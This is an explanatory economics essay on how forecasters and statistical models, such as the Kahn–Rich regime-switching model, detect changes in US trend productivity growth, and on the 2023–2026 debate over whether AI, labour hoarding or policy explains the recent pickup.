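*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects forecasts of long-run growth in output per hour published each January or February. The table shows the forecasts from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in percent a year.

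| Year of forecast | CBO | CEA | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Professional forecasters raised their productivity forecasts only slightly until 2000, when the surge had already lasted about four years. They were most optimistic in February 2004, about a year before growth slowed.

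Individual economists were just as slow to see the change. In 1997 Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, put trend growth at 1.1%, in line with the average of the previous 23 years. Revisions have since raised the figure for even those slow years, to 1.5% over roughly the same period. Economists also had good reason for caution, because output per hour had grown by 3.2% during 1992, as the economy recovered from a recession, and growth had then slowed.

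Economists had been slower still to see the slowdown of 1973. The CEA's estimate of trend growth was 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977. It did not fall to 1.5% until 1979. Many economists believe this delay led the Federal Reserve to set interest rates too low and so contributed to the inflation of the 1970s.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasts of both decades closely, provided that it uses the data available at the time:

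new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate).

A Kalman filter updates its estimate in this way. If the estimate is 1.5% and growth jumps to 2.9%, the estimate rises by only 0.16 percentage points in the first year. It takes almost six years to move halfway to the new rate, and after eight years it has risen by about 0.9 points. The forecasts rose by 0.9 to 1 point between 1995 and 2004.

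A forecaster could learn faster by using a larger fraction. With 0.22, the highest value that Edge and colleagues considered, the estimate moves halfway in about three years, but it also reacts more to noise. If growth varies by 1.5 points from year to year, noise alone typically pushes the estimate 0.5 points away from the true trend, compared with just under 0.4 points at the lower value. Past data are little help in choosing between the two values. One 90% confidence interval for the fraction included zero, a value that would mean the trend never changes.

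### The business cycle or computers

By 1999 most economists could see that productivity had been growing faster for several years, but they disagreed about why. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle, and argued that much of the rest was confined to the industries that made computers and other information technology. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) summarises this view. The business cycle affects productivity because firms are reluctant to dismiss trained workers in a slump, and in the upswing they get more out of their existing staff before they hire. Output per hour therefore rises in a boom even without new technology.

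Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to information technology, counting both the rapid progress in making computers and the gains to firms that bought them. Their method, growth accounting, weights each kind of capital by its share of income, as the TFP calculation does. If computers and software earn 5% of income and their stock grows by 20% a year, they add one percentage point to output growth. The calculation assumes that computers are worth what firms pay for them, so it can't test whether they are.

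The recession of 2001 tested Gordon's explanation. If half of the gain had come from the boom, that half should have disappeared in the slump, but productivity growth stayed fairly strong and reached 4% in the year to mid-2003. The economist Kevin Stiroh found that investment in information technology had spread the gains to industries that did not produce it. Gordon's own estimate of trend growth rose from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003, though part of the increase in 2000 came from changes in how statisticians compiled the national accounts.

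Gordon's doubts about how long the surge would last proved more accurate. Productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, although firms kept buying computers. Gordon (2016), in *Okun's Law and Procyclical Productivity Fluctuations*, also raised the possibility that the 2001–2004 upsurge was partly a result of measurement error. If so, some of the best evidence against the cyclical explanation was also a result of that error.

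Information technology is still the usual explanation for the surge, but it was not a reliable basis for a forecast. In 1995, just before the surge began, the Kansas City Fed's *Has the Productivity Trend Steepened in the 1990s?* set out the case for a computer-driven pickup. It noted that spending on computers had risen along with TFP growth, and that computers might help people find new ideas faster. The same reasoning would have been at least as persuasive in 2005, just as growth was slowing.

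Statistical tests for a break did not settle the dispute either. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) tested monthly output per hour in durable manufacturing for breaks and estimated their dates. The series runs from March 1947 to April 2001, according to the documentation for *US Labor Productivity* in the statistical software package strucchange. Hansen found strong evidence of a break sometime between 1992 and 1996. But durable manufacturing includes computer makers, so Gordon and his opponents would both have expected a break there.

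Hansen's tests apply to a finished series. Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, in *Monitoring Structural Change in Dynamic Econometric Models*, developed tests for data that are still arriving. These tests start from a period when a relationship is known to have been stable and check whether new observations still fit it. Because the test is repeated with every release, each result has to meet a stricter threshold, as it does when searching many possible break dates, and so a change takes longer to detect.

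### Why the latest estimate of a trend is the least reliable

An economist might estimate the trend for 2000 by averaging growth over the eleven years from 1995 to 2005, but at the end of 2000, five of those years are still to come. More complex filters weight the years differently, but they all use later data to estimate the trend in the middle of a series, and those data don't yet exist for the years at the end.

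In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) measured how much this matters for the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below its trend. An error in the trend produces an opposite error in the gap. For each quarter from 1966 to 1997, they calculated the gap with eight methods, using only the figures published at the time, and compared the results with estimates from early 2000 data. The table shows five of the methods.

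| How the method draws the trend | Typical size of the final gap | Typical revision | First estimate had the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.9 points | 5.1 points | 49% of quarters |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 22% |
| Smooth curve (the Hodrick–Prescott filter) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 41% |
| Random walk with drift | 2.4 | 2.8 | 42% |
| The same, with inflation data added | 3.6 | 4.0 | 49% |

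For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. The straight line did worst because growth slowed after 1973, which made a line fitted to the earlier years too steep. The line with a break did best, but Orphanides and van Norden gave it an advantage by assuming that, from 1977 on, economists knew about the 1973 break.

Most of the revisions came from the arrival of data for later quarters, so perfectly accurate first releases would have left most of the problem in place. For the smooth curve, later quarters typically moved the gap by 1.6 points, while changes to published figures moved it by 0.7 points. Around the peaks of booms, this method's first estimate of the gap was on average 2.4 points too low, because the filter had treated part of the boom as a rise in the trend. In 1999, Gordon suspected other economists of making the same mistake.

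Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, reached the same conclusion for productivity itself, using hundreds of past releases of the American figures. The largest changes in estimated trends came from later growth rather than from revisions to the data. For example, the CBO estimates what TFP growth would have been without the business cycle. Its figure for 2010 was 1.2% at first, later fell to 0.6%, and jumped to 3% in 2021, although the official estimate of actual TFP growth in 2010 had stayed near 3% throughout. The CBO had changed its view of how much of that growth was a recovery from recession.

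Goto and colleagues found that revisions to productivity data made more than five years after the first release were at least 60% as large as the normal variation in productivity growth. When they estimated the weights for combining successive releases, the first releases received little weight. Revisions were especially large in the late 1990s, according to Edge and colleagues, and they help explain why forecasts of the trend jumped so suddenly in 2000.

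### A model with two growth rates

James Kahn and Robert Rich, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, designed a regime-switching model to find such changes sooner. Their paper *Tracking the New Economy* (2003) assumes that trend productivity growth is always either high or low, and that nobody can directly observe which. The model estimates both rates from the data. In the Cleveland Fed's recent version, the estimates are 3.0% and 1.3% a year.

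It also estimates the chance of staying in the same regime from one quarter to the next. In the 2003 version, this was 99.0% for high growth and 98.6% for low growth. The expected length of a regime is 1 divided by the chance of leaving it, so high growth would last 100 quarters, or 25 years, on average, and low growth about 18 years. These lengths are rough because they are based on very few switches between regimes.

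Each new quarter of data changes the probability of high growth in two steps. Suppose the probability was 10% last quarter. The model first allows for a switch that may have happened since then:

0.10 × 0.990 + 0.90 × 0.014 = 0.112, or 11.2%.

It then compares how likely the new figures would be under each regime. If the only new figure is productivity growth at an annual rate of 4%, the evidence is weak. Quarterly growth rates have a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so that reading is only about 1.23 times as likely under high growth as under low growth. Multiplying the odds by 1.23 raises the probability from 11.2% to 13.4%. In all, a quarter of excellent growth has raised the probability by a little over three points.

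Quarterly noise tends to reverse itself, so annual figures are steadier, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Even with annual figures, if the two regimes differ by 1.7 points and we ignore switches between them, the probability of being in the high-growth regime takes about nine years on average to rise from 5% to 95%, roughly as long as the surge lasted.

Matthes and Seitelman describe a model of this type that uses TFP alone, with growth rates of 2.0% and 0.6%. Its probability of low growth starts to rise in the late 1960s but reaches 90% only around 1980, seven years after the date economists usually give for the slowdown.

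Because the model assumes only two growth regimes, it can detect a return to the growth of the 1960s but was not designed to detect an acceleration beyond the post-war record. If growth rose to 5%, the model would assign a high probability to the 3.0% regime, the faster of the two. A high probability also does not mean that fast growth will last. The high-growth regime has a 99% chance of continuing each quarter, which gives it a one-in-three chance of ending within ten years.

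### What wages, consumption and hours add

Kahn and Rich shorten the wait by adding three other series. They divide workers' pay and household consumption by hours worked, as they do with output, and adjust for inflation. The standard theory of growth implies that all three ratios share one long-run trend. Labour's share of income is roughly constant, so pay per hour should keep up with output per hour. Consumption should follow too, because households mostly base their spending on the income they expect to last. The model then treats each series as

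shared trend + effect of the business cycle + the series' own noise.

Errors in the three series are partly independent, so a movement in all of them is better evidence of a change in trend than the same movement in productivity alone. The fourth series is total hours worked, with its long-run trend removed. Hours rise and fall strongly with the business cycle, so they help the model separate a cyclical gain in productivity from a lasting one, but the model does not use them to estimate the shared trend.

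When Kahn and Rich used only productivity and hours, the evidence for a return to high growth was inconclusive. Adding either pay or consumption made a large difference. Pay brought the results closer to those of the full model over the whole post-war period, but consumption gave a stronger signal of high growth in the most recent years. However, consumption partly reflects what households believe about the future, so mistaken optimism could also raise it.

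Adding more series does not always help. The two-series version gave fewer and weaker false signals than the full model. Its forecasts of productivity growth one year ahead were almost as accurate, with typical errors of 3.00 points against 2.99. Kahn and Rich later tried adding share prices, which ought to respond quickly to news about long-run growth, but this mostly made the probabilities more erratic. Adding inflation had not improved Orphanides and van Norden's estimates of the gap either, because the extra parameters introduced new errors.

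The choice of divisor mattered even more. When Kahn and Rich divided output, pay and consumption by population instead of hours, the model's two estimated growth rates became identical, so even with three series it could not detect the slowdown of 1973 or the surge of the 1990s. Changes in hours worked per person probably hid the changes in productivity. Hours per person fell by about 15% between the end of the Second World War and the early 1960s, then rose by about 20%.

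### The model's record to 2008

In their 2003 paper, Kahn and Rich calculated the model's probability of high growth using data that ended at successive dates. With data to the second quarter of 1998, the probability was 45%. One quarter later it was 63%, and with data to early 1999 it was above 90%. But the test was easy, because the data included revisions not yet available in 1998, and the growth rates and transition probabilities came from the whole period, including the surge. Kahn and Rich acknowledged that a forecaster in 1986 or 1992 would have thought a return to high growth much less likely.

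In 2006, Kahn and Rich ran a harder test, using the figures as they had stood each August. The model's estimated probability of high growth rose clearly in the 1998 data, and in the 1999 data it was almost the same as with hindsight. The model would therefore have detected the shift, which they date to 1997, within about two years. Professional forecasters raised their estimates sharply in early 2000, so the model would have been between six and eighteen months ahead of them. Even this test slightly overstates the model's performance, because Kahn and Rich had designed the model after fast growth had returned.

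The slowdown of 2005 was the first shift in trend growth after Kahn and Rich built their model. From the third quarter of that year, weak growth in pay raised the model's estimated probability of low growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay upwards, and the probability fell below 5%. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm" and wrote that trend growth was still nearly 3%. Later data showed that the slowdown had in fact begun in about 2005.

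The Cleveland Fed counts this as a second success within about two years. In the August 2006 data, the probability of high growth had clearly fallen, and by August 2007 it was close to the value estimated in hindsight. Both accounts are accurate, but someone who relied on the model in late 2006 would have been confidently wrong. A revision to one of the extra series had cancelled the early warning that those series had produced.

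Other signals were false. After 1973, the model's estimated probability of high growth rose during several recoveries, when productivity was growing fast but it was too early to tell whether this would last. The estimates for the mid-1980s and early 1990s remain ambiguous even with hindsight, and there was another misleading signal around the recession of 2007–2009. Because of this record, the Cleveland Fed advised caution when the model's estimate was 41% in late 2024.

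## US productivity from 2023 to 2026: artificial intelligence, the business cycle or policy

American productivity growth picked up again in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and economists returned to the arguments of 1999. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November, gives the latest official figures. Output per hour in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output grew by 3.7% and hours by 0.1%. Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The bureau is due to publish the first revision on 8 December.

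Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. The average since 1947 is also 2.2%, so growth has only returned to its post-war average after a weak decade. If annual growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points, the 0.7-point difference between the two recent averages is about one standard error.

The size of the pickup also depends on the starting year. In figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in March 2026, productivity rose by 2.1% in 2021, fell by 1.5% in 2022, and then rose by 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. The average for those five years is about 1.6%, hardly higher than in the 2010s. The average is higher if it starts in 2023, which leaves out the 2022 decline, or in late 2019, which adds 2020, when output per hour jumped as firms laid off millions of people.

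### How the figures changed after publication

The next table shows quarterly growth at an annual rate, as the bureau first estimated it and as it stood later.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 2.4% | 3.3%, 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8%, 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
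| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | | 3.6% |

For the five quarters with revisions, the first estimate and the current one differ by one percentage point on average.

On 24 March, less than three weeks after its first estimate, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its figure for productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.8%. Economists had expected a smaller cut, according to Reuters' *US fourth-quarter productivity growth revised sharply lower*. The estimate was down to 1.6% by June and fell to 1.2% in November. The estimate of hours barely changed, but the estimate of output growth fell from 2.6% to 1.0%.

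Estimates for the first half of 2025 were revised in the opposite direction. In August 2025, investingLive (2025) reported productivity growth of −1.8% for the first quarter and 2.4% for the second, and warned that tariffs might be distorting the data. Those figures average 0.3%, while the current ones, −0.1% and 4.2%, average about 2%. RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the second-quarter estimate had been raised from 3.3% to 4.1%, and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics put third-quarter growth at 4.9%. An economist who relied on the latest release would have seen near-stagnation in August 2025 and, by early March 2026, three quarters of growth averaging about 4%.

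Two regular updates account for many of these changes. Early each year, the bureau corrects its monthly survey of employers using fuller payroll records. The March 2026 correction lowered estimated hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, which raised estimated productivity. Each September, another agency revises the national accounts, and the 2026 revision changed output figures going back to 2021. Revisions and new data together raised estimated productivity growth since late 2019 from 1.8% a year in August 2025 to 2.2% now. Most of that increase came from revisions, because the estimate for the period up to mid-2025 has risen to about 2.1%.

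Annual figures are steadier than quarterly ones, since a one-point error in a single quarter's annualised growth changes the level of productivity by only a quarter of a percent. Estimates for 2025 have stayed between 2.1% and 2.3%. *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment* (Jacobs and Krolikowski, March 2026) found no evidence in past revisions that the recent gains would be revised away. So far they have not been, and the November release raised estimated growth from 3.0% to 3.2% for 2024 and from 2.1% to 2.3% for 2025.

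The same release lowered productivity growth for nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, from 2.9% to 2.1% in 2025 and from 2.8% to 2.4% in 2024. Before the revision, their productivity seemed to have grown much faster in 2025 than that of business as a whole, and now it seems to have grown slightly slower. So the revisions may average out for the whole economy and still change where the gains appear to be.

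Revisions also affected the commentary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated second-quarter growth at 1.4% in August 2026 and left that figure unchanged in September. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity in Q2* (2026) said that productivity gains had "lost a bit of vigor". Two months later, the Bureau's estimates were 2.1% for the second quarter and 3.6% for the third. Growth over four quarters still fell, from 2.8% in the first quarter to 2.1% in the third, because the very fast quarters of mid-2025 dropped out of the comparison.

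### What the regime-switching models estimate

In late 2024, before any of the figures in the table, the Cleveland Fed estimated a 41% chance that the economy had entered a high-growth regime. Most of that probability came from data revisions. With the data available in August 2024, Kahn and Rich's model still indicated low growth, despite strong productivity figures for 2023. Statisticians then revised the national accounts back to 2018, which raised estimated productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year. Over five years, this adds only about 1% to the level of output per hour.

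The same revision raised growth in consumption per hour by 0.28 points and in pay per hour by 0.35 points. The Cleveland Fed suspects that these two series raised the probability even more than productivity did. In 2006, an upward revision to pay had caused the model to miss a slowdown, so the 2024 revision was weak evidence too.

Pay has since become weaker evidence of high growth. Adjusted for consumer prices, hourly pay rose by 0.1% in 2023, 2.2% in 2024 and 1.4% in 2025, about half as much in total as productivity. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Kahn and Rich's model, pay keeps up with productivity in the long run, so weak pay counts against a high-growth regime. This assumption could fail if machines are replacing workers. Labour's share would then fall while productivity accelerated, and weak pay caused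 by the new technology would count in the model as evidence against high growth.

The productivity figures alone are weak evidence of whether the US has entered a high-growth regime, as a rough calculation shows. The model's two regimes have growth rates of 3.0% and 1.3%. Growth near their midpoint of 2.15% is about equally likely under either, so the 2.1% growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 barely changes the odds. With yearly noise of 1.5 percentage points, growth of 2.0% in 2023 slightly favours the low regime, and growth of 2.3% in 2025 favours the high regime by the same amount. Only the 3.2% growth in 2024 makes much difference, multiplying the odds of high growth by about 2.2. Someone who gave high growth a 10% chance before 2023 would now give it about 20%.

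The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026) fits separate regime-switching models to labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP). With data to the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth regime is 57% for labour productivity and 21% for TFP. Even 57% is close to what one might assume without recent data. In Kahn and Rich's 2003 regime-switching model, the estimated chances of switching imply that the economy spends about 58% of its time in the high-growth regime. The San Francisco model may have a different long-run average, but the bank's economists also considered 57% too low for a firm conclusion.

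### Why TFP needs adjusting for utilization

The TFP series in the San Francisco model includes a correction for utilization, or how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Ordinary TFP counts a machine the same whether it runs for one shift or two, and an hour of work the same whether the worker is busy or waiting for customers. Like output per hour, ordinary TFP therefore rises in a recovery even if technology has not improved.

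Suppose output grows by 2.5% in a year, hours do not change, capital grows by 3%, and capital earns a third of income. Labour productivity grows by 2.5%. TFP grows by 1.5%, because the additional capital accounts for one percentage point of output growth. If firms also used workers and machines 1.4% more intensively, utilization-adjusted TFP would grow by 0.1%.

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, covers the year to the first quarter of 2026. US labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5% over that year, while utilization-adjusted total factor productivity grew by 0.07%.

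Utilization can't be observed directly. The economist John Fernald, who designed the adjusted series, infers it largely from changes in the length of the working week, because firms that need more output quickly tend to lengthen hours, work their staff harder and run their machines for longer. The correction is therefore an estimate, and any error in it also affects the TFP figure. One year is also too short to judge the trend. If American TFP growth varies by about 1.5 percentage points from year to year, a figure near zero would not be unusual even if the trend were 1%. The adjusted series shows that the recent gain in labour productivity need not reflect better technology, but it can't rule out a modest improvement.

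The San Francisco Fed interprets the gap between labour productivity and TFP as a sign of investment. In its view, firms have given workers better tools, such as software and computing power, which raise labour productivity but not TFP. CSIS disagrees because capital has grown more slowly than it did in 2013–2019, which would be odd in an investment boom.

Both can be right about the arithmetic. By CSIS's figures, labour input growth slowed by about 1.3 points a year. If capital growth had slowed by, say, 0.3 points, capital per hour would still be growing a point faster than before, which would add about a third of a point to productivity growth. Capital per worker would then be rising mainly because firms were adding fewer workers, not because they were buying more machines.

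### Hoarded labour

CSIS attributes most of the pickup to firms that had hoarded labour. As in earlier recoveries, they had surplus staff and could produce more without hiring.

This process can look like a change in trend. Suppose a firm has 100 workers but enough business for only 95. If its sales then grow by 2% a year and it hires nobody, output per worker rises by 2% a year for about two and a half years. By then all 100 workers are fully occupied, and the firm has to hire again.

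CSIS tested this explanation across industries. If firms had kept too many people through 2020 and 2021, hours should have slowed most after 2022 in the industries with the most surplus staff. CSIS found that pattern, and it was clear and statistically significant. It then repeated the test with six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted where hours slowed or where productivity accelerated. When CSIS put surplus staff and an AI measure into the same regression, surplus staff remained a strong predictor, but the AI measure was not one.

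The result is useful because it compares industries within one economy, which rules out causes that affect them all equally. But it may partly be a statistical artefact. If an industry's hours were unusually high in 2021, or if the statistics overstated them, growth from that year would tend to look slow even if no firm had hoarded labour. The industry figures are good evidence that AI had not transformed whole industries by 2024, when they end, but they do not cover 2025 or 2026, when many more firms were using it.

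CSIS also compares the pickup with earlier episodes. From 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5% a year, well above its norm of 3%, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, output grew more slowly and productivity rose because firms cut labour. CSIS groups the current pickup with the post-recession episodes because output growth has hardly changed. It also says that hours are now falling, but in the official totals, nonfarm business hours rose by 1.0% in 2023, were flat in 2024, and rose by 0.4% in 2025.

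The level of productivity is a bigger problem for this account. When firms release hoarded labour, output per hour should rise back to its old path. But in 2022, before the pickup, output per hour was already about on a path of 1.5% annual growth from the end of 2019, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was nearly 5% above that path. The release of surplus workers can't by itself explain a level so far above the old path. Hoarding could still be the main explanation if some other gain from 2020, such as the move to online business, hid its effect in the 2022 figures. Firms may also be running with fewer staff than they will want in the long run.

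Slower growth in the supply of workers would also have held down hours. Firms that want to hire but can't find people may produce more with their existing staff, and in national figures this would look much like the release of hoarded labour. CSIS's comparison between industries is some evidence against this alternative, unless the industries with the most surplus staff in 2021 also had the most trouble hiring later.

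### Evidence for an effect of AI

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab made the best-known case for AI as the cause in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade, and suggested that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". He said it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a new trend. The official figure for 2025 is now 2.3%, which leaves 0.9 percentage points of growth above the earlier average to explain, instead of 1.3.

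The information and communication industries provide more specific evidence. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics noted that their output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Earlier job cuts could have been a correction for overhiring in the pandemic, but the cuts continued while business was booming. Brown inferred that AI was contributing substantially to productivity growth, Fortune reports.

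That inference is plausible for these industries but hard to extend to the whole economy. These industries include the companies that sell AI as well as some of its heaviest users, so their output would rise with demand for AI even if customers gained little from it. Gordon made a similar objection about computer makers in 1999, and it took several more years of data to show that other industries had gained too. Manufacturing has not seen a similar rise so far, with productivity only 0.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

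Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, review the wider evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They report that AI use is growing fast, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI (AI that produces text, images and code). They still expect large and lasting effects eventually.

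The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) describes adoption similarly but is more positive about the trend, which it calls the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005. It finds early signs of benefit among a few large firms outside the technology sector. Gains at a few leading firms would have to be very large to move the national figure. If firms that employ 5% of workers raised their productivity by 10%, and nothing else changed, the national level would rise by about 0.5% in total.

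Timing is another reason for doubt. Productivity grew fastest in 2024, by 3.2%, when few firms made much use of AI. Growth was slower in 2025 and in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while use of AI was spreading quickly. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* concluded that nothing in the previous six quarters suggested that AI had brought a "sea change". But AI could have been making a modest and growing contribution while a temporary boost from the end of the pandemic faded. Annual growth varies by 1.5 percentage points, so an AI effect of a few tenths of a point would not be visible.

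Investment in AI has a clearer effect on output than the use of AI does. Spending on data centres and the chips and equipment inside them has risen sharply. Part of this spending counts as output as soon as American firms build the structures or make the equipment, whether or not anyone later uses the computing power profitably. Carollo and colleagues also find that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. High investment can therefore raise output for a time even if AI has not made the rest of the economy more efficient.

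Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features, which makes productivity harder to measure. If a program costs 10% more because it does more, statisticians should count the extra capability as output. Recording the whole increase as inflation would understate productivity. Overstating it is just as possible, since firms can also raise prices for features that customers hardly use.

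### Older causes and changes of policy

The Cleveland Fed listed several causes of productivity growth that were unrelated to generative AI. Supply chains recovered after the pandemic, so workers no longer had to wait for parts. Some people worked more efficiently from home. Entrepreneurs founded more businesses, and more workers moved between firms, which raises average productivity if they go to more efficient employers.

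These causes differ in how long they might raise growth. A repaired supply chain raises productivity once. The gains from working at home may take several years to appear, because firms have to reorganise offices and routines, but they also end. Faster business formation could raise growth for longer if it continues. A series that combines all of them will show a high growth rate for a few years, whatever happens to technology.

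Policy changed in 2025, too late to have started the pickup. FXStreet (2025), in an August commentary, described effects on productivity in both directions. Lighter regulation could let firms concentrate on their main business, while uncertain trade policy distracted them, and tariffs could protect them from competition and so weaken their incentive to become more efficient. Less low-skilled immigration might encourage firms to invest in machines, but productivity would suffer later if the same policies deterred highly skilled immigrants, who have contributed a great deal to American innovation.

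No one has reliably separated these effects in the national figures, and timing helps little because tariffs, tighter immigration, the AI investment boom and a new tax law all affected the economy in 2025. The tax law, passed in July, let firms deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which made chips for data centres cheaper to buy. If investment raised productivity that year, some of the gain might be due to the tax change rather than to AI. Tariffs also distorted the quarterly pattern, because firms hurried to import goods before the new rates applied. This rush partly explains the weak first quarter and strong second quarter of 2025, so only their average is a useful guide to growth.

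Lower immigration slows growth in the number of workers, which immediately reduces growth in hours worked. Output may take longer to adjust because existing machines and buildings remain, leaving more capital for each worker. Productivity, or output per hour, can then grow faster for a few years even as the economy's total growth slows. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, attributes the continuing expansion to a pickup in labour productivity but puts the economy's trend growth at only 2%, about the same as its actual growth over the previous year.

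### The optimists' replies

The San Francisco Fed's economists are more hopeful than their model's 21% probability of high TFP growth suggests, because the 1990s surge also began with mixed signals. From about mid-1996, labour productivity grew faster than TFP, as it does now. When they reran their model with data only up to 1997, the probability of high growth was rising for both measures and was higher for labour productivity, but neither result was conclusive. They used revised data, so economists at the time would have been even less certain.

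The comparison with the 1990s shows that the present data are compatible with the start of a boom. To show that a boom is likely, the comparison would also have to include the times when similar signals appeared and no boom followed. Kahn and Rich's model, for example, has given several false signals since 1973. If mixed signals like today's had appeared before one real surge and three false starts, they would still be a reason for interest, but the chance of a surge would be perhaps one in four.

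Brynjolfsson replies that a new technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better. He, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 article. To benefit from computers or AI, firms have to redesign jobs, train people, organise their data and write software. The hours spent on this work count as an input in the statistics, but much of the value it produces is not counted as output.

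Productivity statistics can understate progress while a firm invests in a new technology and overstate it once the investment raises output. For example, a firm's 100 workers might normally produce 100 units a year. If the firm assigns five of them to reorganise the business around a new technology, output falls to 95 and measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the five workers are creating a valuable asset. When they later return to their ordinary work, the reorganised firm produces 110 units. Measured productivity then rises by almost 16%, although the real improvement on the original level is only 10%.

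The mechanism is sound and has some historical support. The Cleveland Fed notes that the information technology revolution began in the 1970s, but fast productivity growth came only in the late 1990s. It also cites Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's estimate that the statistics had substantially understated the gains from information technology since the 1990s.

The J-curve, however, could explain the recent figures whether growth was slow or fast. Slow growth can mean that firms are investing in AI, and fast growth that the investment is paying off. The theory is testable only when someone measures the hidden investment separately. It also seems early for large gains, given what is known about adoption. If most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, most of the reorganisation is presumably yet to come, and the theory implies that it should be holding measured productivity down. Brynjolfsson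 could answer that the first adopters are already seeing gains, but those gains would have to outweigh the lower measured productivity of all the firms starting later.

Mismeasurement does not necessarily hide a change in growth. If the statistics understate growth by half a percentage point every year, both the slow and the fast periods look half a point slower, but the difference between them stays the same. The Cleveland Fed's model detected the surge of the 1990s despite such problems. A growing error would be more serious, and the Cleveland Fed accepts that if the statistics have understated growth by more and more since 2005, its model may have missed a return to faster growth.

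### What a wrong reading would cost the budget

The argument matters for public finance because faster productivity growth raises incomes and therefore tax revenue. According to CSIS, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes the forecasts Congress uses, first included an allowance for AI in its baseline in February 2026. The CBO estimates that a difference of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years.

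CSIS calculates that if half of the recent slowdown in hours worked reverses as hiring returns to normal, the government would borrow about $1.1 trillion more than forecast over the decade, or about $2.2 trillion more if all of it reverses. By the CBO's estimate of how productivity growth affects borrowing, overestimating productivity growth by a little more than 0.7 percentage points every year would also add about $2.2 trillion.

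The larger figure is a very bad case, because it assumes that the forecasts already depend on keeping all of that gain. In August 2025, the CBO still expected productivity growth to settle at only 1.5% by 2030, according to FXStreet. If growth returned to the 1.3% that CSIS gives for 2013–2019, it would be 0.2 points below that forecast, which would cost about $600 billion. The February 2026 baseline presumably assumes somewhat faster growth, so the shortfall would now be larger.

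Forecasting too cautiously would also produce a large error. If the CBO planned for 1.5% growth and productivity kept growing at the 2.2% average since late 2019, the government would borrow about $2.1 trillion less than forecast, and Congress would have raised taxes or cut programmes more than it needed to. The Federal Reserve faces a similar choice over interest rates and has to make it sooner. In the 1990s its officials held off raising rates partly because they believed that productivity was accelerating. They judged the trend correctly that time, unlike in the 1970s. Consumer prices were 3.7% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier on the measure that Li reports, so a mistaken belief in faster growth could again be damaging well before there is enough productivity data to settle the question.

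## Tests that use several series: Nordhaus's singularity tests and interest rates

Output per hour can rise because firms use AI, because they stop hiring, or because a tax law makes machines cheaper, and the productivity series may look much the same in each case. One way to narrow down the cause is to work out what else should happen if a theory is right. If computers are replacing workers across the economy, productivity should rise, the owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of the capital stock.

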